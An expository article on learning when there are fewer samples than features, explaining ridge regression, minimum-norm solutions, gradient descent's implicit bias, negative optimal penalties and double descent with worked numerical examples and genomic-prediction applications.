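# Learning from fewer samples than features: how ridge regression, sparse linear models and neural networks compare

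## What changes when there are fewer samples than features?

Supervised learning uses cases with known labels, such as diagnoses, to learn to predict the label of a new case from its measurements. Each case is a sample and each measurement is a feature, so the data form a table with n rows, one per sample, and p columns, one per feature. Classical statistics developed around tables with far more rows than columns. Modern biology and brain imaging often produce tables with far more columns than rows, which statisticians call high-dimensional data.

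The reasons for having fewer samples than features are mostly practical. Kolberg, Kreuer and colleagues (2025), in *TabPFN-Wide*, point out that patients are expensive to recruit, slow to follow and, for rare diseases, scarce, while a modern instrument measures thousands of quantities in each of them. Humans have roughly 20,000 protein-coding genes, so a table of gene expression (how active each gene is in a tissue sample) can have about 20,000 columns. *KGroups* (2026), a paper on choosing features, uses 14 biological benchmark datasets with between 50 and 203 samples; the largest has 187 samples and 19,993 features, or about 107 features per sample. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* (2026) uses 5,000 features of DNA methylation, a chemical mark on the genome, from only 37 blood samples. The prediction tasks in *TabOmics*, a comparison by López-García, Bote-Curiel and colleagues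 (2026), have up to 57,133 features.

A genotyping array, which reads places in the genome where people commonly differ, returns several hundred thousand genetic markers per person, so even a study of 100,000 people has fewer samples than features. In brain connectivity studies, each feature measures how closely the activity of two brain regions moves together. Dividing the brain into 400 regions gives 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 features per scan.

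### Training error, test error and where errors come from

A linear model, the simplest for such a table, multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds the results. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, write this model for the whole table as y = Xθ + ε, where X is the n-by-p table of features, y holds the n labels, θ holds the p unknown coefficients and ε is noise. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to estimate θ, picks the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared differences between labels and predictions.

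Training error is a model's average error on the samples used to fit it, and test error is its average error on new samples. Only test error matters for prediction. A model overfits when it fits patterns that appear in the training samples only by chance, and it underfits when it is too inflexible to fit the real pattern.

Suppose a researcher could collect the training sample again and again and refit the model each time. For a given new case, the predictions would scatter around some average. Bias is the distance between that average and the true value; variance is the size of the scatter. The expected squared error then splits into three parts:

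expected error = bias² + variance + σ²

Here σ² is the noise in the labels, which no model can remove. The rest, bias² plus variance, is the excess error, which a better method can reduce.

Regularisation means accepting a worse fit to the training data in return for a more stable model. Ridge regression does this by penalising large coefficients. *High-Dimensional Data with Measurement Error* reports that, on 20 age-related features in the methylation data, ridge regression had a higher training error than least squares but gave a complete and stable solution. The ridge model's mean squared error on samples held back from fitting was 25.30.

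### Why infinitely many models fit perfectly

Take two samples and three features. The first sample has features (1, 0, 1) and label 1; the second has features (0, 1, 1) and label 1. A linear model reproduces both labels if

θ₁ + θ₃ = 1 and θ₂ + θ₃ = 1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives θ₁ = θ₂. If their common value is t, then θ₃ must be 1 − t. Every vector of the form (t, t, 1 − t) therefore fits the data exactly, including (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0), (½, ½, ½) and (−50, −50, 51).

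These models all have zero training error but disagree about new cases. For the input (1, 0, 0) the prediction is t, which can be any number. For a general input the prediction is x₃ + t(x₁ + x₂ − x₃), so the models agree only where x₁ + x₂ = x₃. For example, they all predict 2 for (1, 1, 2), the sum of the two training inputs. The training data determine the prediction only along some directions of feature space.

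The same thing happens in any table with n below p. There are n equations for p unknowns, so the coefficients can move in at least p − n directions without changing any training prediction. With 37 samples and 5,000 features, that is at least 4,963 directions. The textbook formula for least squares, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, fails here because XᵀX has no inverse. *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) studies how test error depends on which of the solutions that fit the training data equally well a method returns.

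An exact fit is also very weak evidence. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) notes that if p is at least n and the samples are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), some linear model fits any set of labels exactly. If the labels 1 and 1 above were changed to 5 and −2, the coefficients (5, −2, 0) would fit them exactly. A laboratory could shuffle its patients' diagnoses at random and still reach zero training error.

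The difficulty remains even when the labels contain no noise. Suppose the true coefficients in the example are (1, 1, 0). A method that chooses t = ⅓ predicts ⅓ for the noiseless input (1, 0, 0), where the true value is 1, even though its linear form is correct. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, trace the bias of such models to two sources. The model may be unable to express the true relationship, and the training samples may leave part of the feature space unseen. The second source causes bias even when the model has the right form.

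### Something has to choose

The data don't determine t, so the method has to. Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty gives t = ⅓, while the usual sparse method gives t = 0, so for the input (1, 0, 0) they predict ⅓ and 0 respectively. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one model over others that fit equally well. This is unrelated to the bias in the error formula. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) distinguishes this tie-breaking from regularisation, which gives up some fit. The distinction is useful when n is below p, because a method with no penalty still has to break the tie.

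An inductive bias can be a hard restriction, which rules some models out, or a soft preference, which only ranks them. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues for soft preferences because a restriction does harm whenever it is slightly wrong. His example is a polynomial with many terms and a penalty on each term that grows with its power. This model fits a straight line when the data lie on one, but can still use the higher terms when they don't.

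The preference may also be unintended. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) works through an example of fitting a curve with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials of increasing degree. In their usual scaling, a high-degree curve needs a larger coefficient than a low-degree curve of the same size. A method that keeps coefficients small therefore favours low-degree curves purely because of the scaling convention. Similarly, recording one feature of a laboratory dataset in millimetres instead of centimetres can change which exact fit such a method produces.

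No preference is right for every problem. The no-free-lunch theorems, which Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss, establish that for any learning algorithm there is some source of data on which it does badly. The harder question is whether a general preference for "simple" models can be justified anyway. Wilson thinks it can, and he relies on a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

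R(h) is the expected error of model h on new data, R̂(h) is its training error, Δ is the range of the error measure, and P(h) is the weight we gave h before seeing the data. Neither p nor the number of parameters appears in the bound, so a model from an enormous class can have a good guarantee if we gave it a high weight beforehand.

In a two-class problem with 37 samples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the bound guarantees an error rate below one half on new cases only if ln(1/P(h)) is below about 15.5, which corresponds to a description of roughly 22 bits. Naming one feature out of 5,000 already takes about 12 bits, so the guarantee covers little more than a rule based on a single feature. If earlier biology had narrowed the candidates to 20, naming one would take only about 4 bits, and the same 37 samples could support a richer model. Fitted models often do better than such bounds guarantee,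 but prior knowledge still reduces the number of samples needed.

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the bound does not justify the preference. It is tight only if the models that fit the data have a high prior weight, which is an assumption about the problem. They argue that calling such models simple adds no justification, because a model that is short in one coding can be long in another. The objection seems right, especially when n is far below p. With 5,000 features, 37 samples are too few to check most assumptions, so the grounds for a preference have to come largely from outside the data.

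### Few samples, many zeros and few relevant features

People use "sparse" to describe three largely unrelated situations. A table can have few samples relative to its number of features, it can consist mostly of zeros, or its label can depend on only a few of the features. In the last case the target is sparse, whereas a dense target depends a little on very many features.

An exercise in the textbook by Bandeira and colleagues separates having fewer samples than features from having a table of mostly zeros and from having a sparse target. It draws 500 samples with 1,000 features from a normal distribution, so practically no entry in the table is zero. It then makes the target sparse by setting the first ten coefficients to one and all others to zero. Giving all 1,000 coefficients a small non-zero value would make the target dense without changing the table.

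Tables full of zeros are common in text analysis, where most documents use only a small part of the vocabulary, and a collection of a million documents can easily have more samples than features. Rare features in such tables can cause a problem of scale. López-García and colleagues consider a yes-or-no feature that equals 1 in 0.1% of the training rows. Standardisation (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) turns that 1 into about 30, far outside the usual range in their model's training data, so they cap such values at 10. This problem of scale does not leave the coefficients undetermined in the way that n below p does.

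A small dataset may not be enough to determine whether the target is sparse. In the two-sample example, a label that depends only on the third feature fits the data as well as one that depends equally on the first two.

### Features and parameters

A parameter is a number that a method adjusts during fitting. A linear model has one coefficient per feature, so it has as many parameters as features, but in a neural network the two numbers can differ. Rocks and Mehta simulate a network with 512 training samples and 128 features, so n is four times p. The network first passes the features through a hidden layer, a set of units that each compute a nonlinear function of a random weighted sum of the inputs, and then fits one weight per hidden unit. The researcher can choose any number of hidden units. Once there are 512, the training error falls to zero, even though there are more samples than features.

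Models with more parameters than samples are called "overparameterised". *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) states that most networks used in practice are overparameterised, so infinitely many settings of their weights fit the data. When p is large, the weights can far outnumber the samples. For example, a single layer that connects 20,000 features to 100 hidden units has two million weights, while there may be only 200 samples.

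The number of parameters is a poor guide to what a method can do with few samples. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite the family of curves sin(αx), which has only one parameter but can fit any two-class labels on any number of suitably placed points. The model of López-García and colleagues has 7.3 million parameters, but training on artificial tables fixes all of them in advance, and standard use doesn't adjust them to the user's own samples.

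### Five kinds of model

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the squared training error plus λ times the sum of squared coefficients, where λ is the ridge penalty. It shrinks all coefficients and tends to spread weight over many features.

Sparse linear models set most coefficients to exactly zero. The best known is the lasso, which penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values instead of the sum of their squares.

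A fully connected network stacks layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer and applies a nonlinear function to it. The network can represent interactions and curves that no linear model can. Its inductive bias comes from its width, depth, starting weights and training method.

In structured models, known relations among the features, such as position in an image, links in a graph or a physical law, determine which connections exist and which weights are shared. Wilson describes the convolutional network, the classic model for images, as a fully connected network with many weights removed and others forced to be equal, so it responds to a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears.

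Pre-trained models use what they learned from other data. For tables, the main kind is the prior-fitted network, a transformer (the architecture behind modern language models) trained on a very large number of synthetic datasets to predict labels. It takes the labelled samples and the new cases together as input and returns predictions without refitting. Early versions could handle only a few hundred features, but *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports benchmarks on tables of up to 1,000 rows by 20,000 features.

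## How does ridge regression choose among the models that fit?

In matrix form, ridge regression minimises

‖y − Xθ‖² + λ‖θ‖²

where ‖·‖² denotes a sum of squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution in its usual form:

θ̂ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Without the λI term this is the least-squares formula, which fails when n is below p because some eigenvalues of XᵀX are zero. Hastie (2020) points out in *Ridge Regularization* that adding λI raises every eigenvalue by λ, so with any positive penalty the inverse exists and there is exactly one solution. Ordinary least-squares software can produce the same answer if the user adds p artificial samples to the table. Each has label 0 and a different feature set to √λ, with all its other features set to zero. The table then has n + p rows, and the artificial ones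 pull every coefficient towards zero.

### A cheaper form for wide tables

The matrix XᵀX has p rows and p columns. With 20,000 genes it has 400 million entries, and solving the system takes on the order of p³, or 8 × 10¹², operations. An equivalent formula avoids this cost:

θ̂ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

The two forms agree because (XᵀX + λI)Xᵀ and Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI) both equal XᵀXXᵀ + λXᵀ. The matrix to invert is now K + λI, where K = XXᵀ is only n × n. With 200 patients, K has 40,000 entries. Computing K takes about pn², or 8 × 10⁸, multiplications, and solving the system adds very little.

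Each entry of K is the inner product of two samples (the sum of their feature-by-feature products), which measures how similar they are. If α = (K + λI)⁻¹y, the prediction for a new case is the sum of its inner products with the n training samples, weighted by the entries of α. Ridge regression can therefore predict without computing the 20,000 coefficients.

The example from the previous section had two samples, (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), both with label 1. Each has inner product 2 with itself and 1 with the other. For λ = 1 the equations are 3α₁ + α₂ = 1 and α₁ + 3α₂ = 1, so both weights are ¼. The coefficients are a quarter of the first sample plus a quarter of the second, which is (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). This model predicts 0.75 for both samples instead of 1. As λ falls towards zero, the weights approach ⅓ and the coefficients approach (⅓, ⅓, ⅔), which fit both labels exactly.

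### How much ridge shrinks each direction

The singular value decomposition shows what the penalty does. It splits the table into perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in feature space, each with a matching pattern u₁, u₂, … across the samples and a singular value s₁, s₂, … that measures how far the samples spread along that direction. At most n singular values are above zero. In these terms the ridge solution is

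θ̂ = Σ [ s / (s² + λ) ] (u·y) v

where the sum runs over the directions with s above zero. At λ = 0 the bracket is 1/s. The penalty therefore multiplies the unpenalised coefficient along each direction by

s² / (s² + λ)

This factor is close to one where the samples spread widely and close to zero where they hardly differ.

In the example, s² is 3 along (1, 1, 2) and 1 along (1, −1, 0), so with λ = 1 the factors are ¾ and ½. With labels 1 and 1, the whole solution shrank by a quarter because those labels involve only the strong direction. Labels of 2 and 0 involve both directions, and the unpenalised solution is then the sum of (⅓, ⅓, ⅔) from the strong direction and (1, −1, 0) from the weak one. Ridge regression multiplies the first part by ¾ and the second by ½, giving (0.75, −0.25, 0.5).

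The third direction, (1, 1, −1), is perpendicular to both samples. No term in the sum involves it, so the ridge estimate has no component along it at any λ. This explains the bias in the earlier noiseless example. The true coefficients (1, 1, 0) equal (⅓, ⅓, ⅔) plus ⅔ of (1, 1, −1), and ridge regression misses the second part.

The sum of the shrinkage factors is the model's effective dimension, the number of directions it effectively estimates. In the example, it is 2 at λ = 0 and 1.25 at λ = 1. It cannot exceed n, however many features the table has.

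Ridge regression spreads weight across correlated features. It gives identical columns identical coefficients and pulls the coefficients of strongly correlated columns towards each other. In gene-expression data, where groups of genes have expression levels that rise and fall together, it therefore rarely gives a single gene in a group a large coefficient.

### Two routes to the minimum-norm solution

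The limit (⅓, ⅓, ⅔) is the minimum-norm solution. Among the exact fits (t, t, 1 − t), the sum of squares 2t² + (1 − t)² is smallest at t = ⅓. The ridge limit is the minimum-norm solution for any table, because every other exact fit is the limit plus a vector perpendicular to all the training samples. Adding that vector leaves the training predictions unchanged and increases the sum of squares.

Gradient descent reaches the same point without a penalty. This is the basic training method behind neural networks. It repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the training error fastest:

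θ ← θ + h Xᵀ(y − Xθ)

where h sets the step size. Each step adds a weighted sum of the training samples. If the coefficients start at zero, they always remain such a weighted sum, and only one exact fit has that form. In the example with h = 0.1, the first four steps give 0.1, 0.17, 0.219 and 0.253 times (1, 1, 2), and the multiplier tends to ⅓.

The model that gradient descent reaches depends on where it starts. From (1, 1, −1), it ends at (4/3, 4/3, −⅓), which also fits exactly. It ends there because no step changes the coefficients along a direction that the samples don't cover. So the tendency toward small coefficients comes from both the method and its starting point.

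### Many small effects: the Bayesian view and genomic prediction

Suppose that, before seeing any data, each coefficient is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σ_θ², and that the noise is normal with variance σ². Hastie notes that the average of θ given the data is then exactly the ridge solution with

λ = σ² / σ_θ²

Ridge regression is the right method for a dense target made of many small, independent effects. The best penalty is larger when the labels are noisier or the typical effect is smaller.

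Animal and plant breeders use the same model. They predict an individual's genetic merit from many thousands of markers, and two of their standard methods take their names from "best linear unbiased prediction", or BLUP. RR-BLUP treats the marker effects as independent draws with a common variance, which is the assumption above. GBLUP doesn't estimate marker effects at all. It starts from a genomic relationship matrix G = XXᵀ/c, which records how similar each pair of individuals is across their centred markers, with c a scaling constant. It then assumes that genetic values have covariance σ_g²G and predicts them as

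ĝ = G (G + (σ²/σ_g²) I)⁻¹ y

Substituting G = K/c turns this into K(K + λI)⁻¹y with λ = cσ²/σ_g², which is Hastie's formula for the fitted values of ridge regression. Marker effects with variance σ_θ² give genetic values with covariance σ_θ²XXᵀ = cσ_θ²G, so σ_g² = cσ_θ² and the penalty λ is again σ²/σ_θ². RR-BLUP, GBLUP and ridge regression therefore make the same predictions when they use the same variances.

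Breeders can set the penalty from heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. If that share is H, then λ = c(1 − H)/H. With 50,000 standardised markers, c is 50,000, so a heritability of one half gives λ = 50,000. The penalty is this large because each marker is likely to contribute little.

Dobriban and Wager, in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, analysed the error of ridge regression under such a dense model, allowing any correlations among the features. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, recount that the best penalty in that setting is p divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. For the breeding example this again gives 50,000. Patil and colleagues prove that the same penalty stays optimal when the features of new cases are correlated differently from those in the training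 data, provided the effects don't change. They also call such random, evenly spread effects generally unrealistic. The assumption fails for a trait that depends mostly on three genes, and for one whose effects line up with the main patterns of variation in the features.

### Choosing the penalty from the data

Usually nobody knows the variances, so researchers choose λ by estimating test error. Leave-one-out cross-validation fits the model n times, each time without one sample, and predicts the missing label. For ridge regression a single fit is enough. If H = K(K + λI)⁻¹ is the matrix that turns labels into fitted values, then

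leave-one-out error for sample i = (yᵢ − ŷᵢ) / (1 − Hᵢᵢ)

In the example with λ = 1, each training error is 0.25 and each Hᵢᵢ is 0.625, so the formula gives 0.25/(1 − 0.625) = ⅔. Fitting to the second sample alone gives the coefficients (0, ⅓, ⅓), which predict ⅓ for the first sample. Its label is 1, so this gives an error of ⅔ again.

Generalised cross-validation replaces each Hᵢᵢ with the average of the Hᵢᵢ, which is the effective dimension divided by n. At λ = 0 both rules give 0/0, because the training errors are zero and the effective dimension equals n, but the ratio has a limit as λ approaches 0, which is ½ in the example. Both rules can therefore estimate test error even for a model whose training error is zero.

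Until recently, the theory behind generalised cross-validation for wide tables mostly assumed that the true relationship is linear. *Uniform Consistency of Generalized Cross-Validation for Ridge Regression* (Shinkyu, 2026) relaxes this assumption. It shows that if n and p grow together at a fixed ratio other than one, and the mean squared gap between the true relationship and its best linear approximation tends to zero, the generalised cross-validation score converges to the test error at every λ in a fixed range at once, including zero and some negative values. The λ with the lowest score is then asymptotically as good as the best in the range. Because the gap must vanish, the result doesn't cover strongly nonlinear relationships. Earlier work had already allowed nonlinear relationships without this requirement, but it needed stronger limits on extreme labels.

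Shinkyu's simulations use 100 samples and between 10 and 4,000 features, which are all mutually correlated and have the same coefficient. With 1,000 features and noise variance 1, the error was 1.192 with the chosen penalty and 1.182 with the best possible one. When the true relationship also contained a nonlinear term, the two errors were 1.438 and 1.424. The largest gap in the linear case, 1.528 against 1.394, came at 110 features, just above the number of samples. These results go somewhat beyond the theorem, which requires the variance along every direction to stay bounded as the number of features p grows. In the simulations, the variance along the strongest direction is 1 + 0.1p, which grows without bound.

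Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, compute the penalty from an equation instead of searching for it:

λ = σ² × Σw / Σwθ_v², with w = s⁴ / (s² + λ)³

where θ_v is the true coefficient along direction v. The penalty is the noise variance divided by a weighted average of the squared coefficients, much like the Bayesian formula. Since λ appears on both sides, they start from a guess and repeat the calculation until it settles, which they prove happens when the noise is low enough. In practice they plug in estimates of σ² and θ from preliminary ridge fits, and on synthetic data this came close to the best achievable error.

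If there is any noise, the right-hand side is positive, so this rule never gives a zero or negative penalty. This is because the equation minimises error at the training inputs, where the minimum-norm solution has no bias. At new inputs that solution is biased, and the best penalty can be negative.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

The best ridge penalty can be close to zero even when a model has far more features than samples, although the usual advice is to regularise such models strongly. Kobak, Lomond and Sanchez (2020) found this in *The Optimal Ridge Penalty for Real-world High-dimensional Data*, where they predicted ten clinical measurements in 64 rats from the expression of 3,116 genes. With 50 randomly chosen genes, cross-validation clearly favoured a positive penalty. With all 3,116 genes, the smallest penalty they tried was best for five of the ten measurements. For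 four others, an intermediate penalty was best, but a penalty near zero did almost as well.

One explanation is that the many weak directions in a wide table already act as a penalty. Suppose we add q columns of random numbers to the table, each number with mean zero and variance λ/q, and compute the minimum-norm solution. The extra columns add their inner products to K. As q grows, these inner products approach λ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere, so the sum approaches K + λI. The coefficients of the original features then converge to the ridge solution with penalty λ, even though we applied no explicit penalty. Real weak features have much the same effect if they contribute little to the label, even though they aren't pure noise.

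The hidden penalty can be too large. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) derives a simple approximation for the case of added noise columns, in which the best explicit penalty equals the best total penalty minus the penalty the noise columns supply. The best explicit penalty is therefore negative when the noise columns supply more than the best total.

A negative λ makes the factor s²/(s² + λ) larger than one. In the three-feature example, λ = −0.5 gives factors of 1.2 and 2, so the coefficients become (0.4, 0.4, 0.8) when both labels are 1. λ has to stay above the negative of the smallest non-zero s², which is −1 here, because the factor for the weakest direction grows without limit as λ approaches that value.

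Kobak and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation with 64 samples and correlated features that all had the same coefficient, so that the whole signal lay along the direction of greatest variance. The best penalty became negative at about 600 features and reached −150 at 1,000. The size of the hidden penalty follows from an equation that Patil and colleagues use. For large n and p, ridge regression keeps on average a fraction a/(a + κ) of the true coefficient along a direction with feature variance a, where κ solves

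κ = λ/n + (1/n) Σ κa / (a + κ)

and the sum runs over all p directions. The first term is the explicit penalty. The second comes from the data and remains when λ is zero.

In the simulation with 1,000 features, one direction has variance 101 and the other 999 have variance 1. Solving the equation at λ = 0 gives κ ≈ 14.8, so the model keeps about 87% of the true coefficient along the strong direction. A ridge regression on that direction alone would need a penalty of about 950 to shrink the coefficient as much, although its best penalty would be about 10. Lowering λ to −150 raises the share kept to about 89%. A more negative penalty would recover more of the signal but also add more noise along the weak directions.

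Wu and Xu (2020) proved in *On the Optimal Weighted ℓ2 Regularization in Overparameterized Linear Regression* that when p is above n and there is very little noise, the sign of the best penalty depends on where the signal lies. The best penalty is negative if the typical squared coefficient is larger along high-variance directions, and positive, even with no noise, if it is larger along low-variance directions. With enough noise, the best penalty is positive in either case, and when p is below n it is never negative.

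Patil and colleagues replaced this strict ordering with a weaker condition that compares the alignment of the signal with the noise level. It covers, for example, a signal split equally between the strongest and the weakest direction, where they found that the best penalty was negative at low noise. They also showed that a change between training and test data can make the best penalty negative even when p is below n, for instance if the true effects are twice as large in the test data.

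How much a negative penalty improves accuracy depends on the noise. In Shinkyu's linear simulation with 4,000 features, generalised cross-validation chose a penalty of about −450 on average, on the scale used here, and the error was 1.118, against 1.129 for the minimum-norm solution. That is a small gain, and most software doesn't allow negative penalties. Patil and colleagues report much larger gains in a simulation with noise variance 0.01. A practical precaution is to extend the search for λ down to zero. If the estimated error is lowest there, the table probably provides enough shrinkage without a penalty.

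A negative penalty is also poorly targeted, since it enlarges the solution most along low-variance directions when the high-variance direction is the one that needs enlarging. Freeman (2025), in *Shrinkage to Infinity*, instead multiplies the whole minimum-norm solution by a constant above one. He proves that this lowers test error when p is far larger than n and the signal lies sufficiently along high-variance directions. For the simulation of Kobak and colleagues with 1,000 features, the large-sample formulas give an excess error of about 0.26 for the minimum-norm solution, 0.24 with the best negative penalty and 0.12 after multiplying the minimum-norm solution by 1.13. However, the constant must be estimated from the data, and the best constant is exactly one when the features are uncorrelated with equal variance and the labels have no noise.

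### Early-stopped gradient descent against tuned ridge

Gradient descent also regularises if it stops before reaching an exact fit. After t steps from zero, it has multiplied the minimum-norm coefficient along each direction by

1 − (1 − hs²)ᵗ

More gradient descent steps correspond to a smaller ridge penalty, with λ roughly 1/(ht), but the match isn't exact. In the three-feature example, four steps with h = 0.1 keep 76% of the strong direction and 34% of the weak one, whereas ridge with λ = 1 keeps 75% and 50%. For nearly the same shrinkage of the strong direction, gradient descent shrinks the weak direction more, which helps when the weak directions contain mostly noise.

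Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, proved a general comparison. For any λ ≥ 0 there is a stopping time at which the excess error of gradient descent is, with high probability, at most a constant times that of ridge regression. The conditions are as follows:

- The true relationship is linear, and the noise has mean zero and a variance bounded above and below.
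- The features are linear combinations of independent variables without heavy tails.
- The ratio of signal to noise has an upper limit.
- The true coefficients along different principal directions are uncorrelated, as they are if their signs are random. Wu and colleagues regard this condition as a technical convenience.
- The step size is small enough for stable descent: h is at most one divided by the largest s².

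The constant depends on the limit on the signal-to-noise ratio and on the tails of the features, but not on n or p. It can be well above one, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that gradient descent outperforms ridge regression on a particular dataset. For the dense Bayesian model, gradient descent can't do better on average, because ridge regression with the right penalty is optimal.

Gradient descent pulls ahead when the signal is strongly concentrated in high-variance directions. Suppose the feature variance along the j-th direction falls as j⁻ᵇ, with b above 1, and let r measure the concentration of the signal: the sum of θⱼ² × (variance)¹⁻²ʳ must stay bounded, which is a stricter demand for larger r. The best rate that any method can guarantee over all such problems is

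n^(−2br/(1 + 2br))

Early-stopped gradient descent achieves this rate for every r ≥ 0, but ridge regression achieves it only up to r = 1. For r > 1, there are problems on which ridge's error falls no faster than n^(−2b/(1 + 2b)), whatever the penalty. Ridge needs a small λ to avoid shrinking the strong directions, but a small λ also lets in noise from the weak ones.

With b = 2 and r = 3, the exponents are −12/13 for gradient descent and −4/5 for ridge. At 200 samples, the difference is less than a factor of two, and the unknown constants could easily cancel or reverse it. For typical biomedical sample sizes, the result is a good reason to try early stopping, but not to expect a large improvement.

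Stopping early doesn't remove the hidden penalty that weak directions create either. Wu and colleagues constructed a problem with one strong direction and at least n² − 1 very weak ones, where gradient descent's excess error falls no faster than n^(−0.2) at any stopping time. Stochastic gradient descent, which here uses each sample only once, reaches an error of order log(n)/n on the same problem. Wu and colleagues' comparison with ridge leaves out negative penalties, but they conjecture that gradient descent would still match ridge if it could take steps large enough that the coefficients overshoot and oscillate while the training error keeps falling.

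## Is the boundary where samples equal features?

For unpenalized least squares with uncorrelated features, the boundary is where the number of samples, n, equals the number of features, p. Test error rises without limit as n approaches p from either side. A well-chosen ridge penalty removes this peak. Correlated features can produce a peak at a much smaller n, and in neural networks the position of the peak depends little on the number of input features.

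### The error curve for uncorrelated features

Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derived the error of the minimum-norm solution for large n and p. In the simplest case the features are independent with variance one and the true relationship is linear. Let γ = p/n, let σ² be the noise variance, and let r² be the sum of the squared true coefficients, which here is also the variance of the noiseless labels. The excess error is then

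σ²γ / (1 − γ) for γ below 1

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ² / (γ − 1) for γ above 1

For γ below 1, the minimum-norm solution is ordinary least squares, which has no bias, so all of its excess error is variance. For γ above 1, the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. A model that always predicts the mean label has an excess error of r².

Ridge regression has its lowest error at λ = pσ²/r², which is p divided by the signal-to-noise ratio, as in the previous section. With ℓ = λ/n = γσ²/r², that lowest error is

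σ² [ √((1 − γ + ℓ)² + 4γℓ) − (1 − γ + ℓ) ] / 2ℓ

This example and the table use r² = 5 and σ² = 1. At γ = 2, ℓ is 0.4, the square root is 1.887 and 1 − γ + ℓ is −0.6, so the error is 2.487/0.8 = 3.11. The table gives the error at other values of γ, with the matching number of samples for a dataset of 1,000 features.

| p/n | n if p = 1,000 | No penalty | Tuned ridge | Predicting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
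| 0.5 | 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1,111 | 9.00 | 1.59 | 5 |
| 1.05 | 952 | 20.24 | 1.89 | 5 |
| 1.25 | 800 | 5.00 | 2.24 | 5 |
| 2 | 500 | 3.50 | 3.11 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.61 | 4.59 | 5 |

Without a penalty, the model is worse than predicting the mean whenever p/n is between 0.83 and 1.25. Tuned ridge has an error of 1.79 at n = p, with no visible change in trend there. For a dense target and uncorrelated features, a tuned model improves steadily with more samples.

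Tuning λ matters most near n = p. It hardly matters at ten features per sample, where both methods do little better than predicting the mean. A hundred samples contain too little information about 1,000 equally important, unrelated features for any choice of λ to give good predictions.

### Why the error peaks and then falls again

Suppose two samples with two features each are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and the true coefficients are (1, 1). The noiseless labels are then 2 and 2.1, and least squares recovers the coefficients exactly. If noise raises the second label to 2.2, the only exact fit is (0, 2). An error of 0.1 in one label moves each coefficient by 1 because the samples are almost parallel and only one set of coefficients fits both labels exactly.

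If we add a third feature, with values 1 and −1 in the two samples, the same error in the second label changes no coefficient of the minimum-norm solution by more than 0.05. Many solutions now fit both labels exactly, and some of them need only small coefficients to fit the error.

The same thing happens in large tables. An unpenalised fit divides by the singular values of the table, so a direction with a tiny singular value magnifies the noise. For independent features, the squared non-zero singular values divided by n range from about (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)². The lower end is 0.09 at γ = 0.5 and 0.17 at γ = 2, but only 0.0006 at γ = 1.05. Instead of dividing by a singular value s, ridge regression multiplies by s/(s² + λ), which never exceeds 1/(2√λ), so it limits how much any direction can magnify the noise.

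Researchers call the full curve "double descent". As p grows, test error can fall and then rise, as textbooks describe, but past the peak it falls again. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) traces observations of similar behaviour back to work by Opper in 1995, before the name existed.

The second descent happens because variance falls from 20 at γ = 1.05 to 1 at γ = 2 and 0.11 at γ = 10. Bias grows at the same time because the minimum-norm solution misses whatever the n samples don't cover. For independent features, it captures on average only a fraction n/p of the signal. The total error therefore reaches a minimum of 3.47 at about 1.8 features per sample, then climbs towards 5. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns, double descent does not imply that larger models always generalise better.

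When the signal is weak, the second descent does not produce a useful model. Hastie and colleagues' formula implies that if r² is no larger than σ², the minimum-norm solution predicts worse than the mean at every p above n. A trait with a heritability of one half has r² equal to σ², so an unpenalised model with more uncorrelated markers than individuals would predict it less accurately than the mean does.

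These calculations hold the total signal fixed as p grows, but in practice measuring more features may capture more of the signal. Hastie and colleagues also analysed this case. If the measured features capture a share γ/(1 + γ) of the signal, again with r² = 5 and σ² = 1, then by their formulas the minimum-norm solution has its lowest error at about 5.5 features per sample. The best unpenalised model therefore has far more features than samples, but its error is 4.62, only slightly below 5. Tuned ridge reaches 4.16 at about 1.4 features per sample, close to the ratio where the unpenalised model does worst.

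### When more samples make a model worse

Read upwards, the table shows how the error changes when a laboratory keeps its 1,000 features and collects more samples. Without a penalty, the error is 3.5 with 500 samples and about 20 with 952. While there are fewer samples than features, the error is lowest at about 553 samples, and the laboratory would need nearly 1,300 to do better.

Extra samples can increase the prediction error because each one adds an equation that the model has to satisfy exactly, noise included, while the number of coefficients available to absorb the noise stays the same. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the distribution of the prediction error as well as its average, so confidence intervals at two sample sizes can confirm the effect. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* points out that bias can also increase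 with n if the true relationship is nonlinear.

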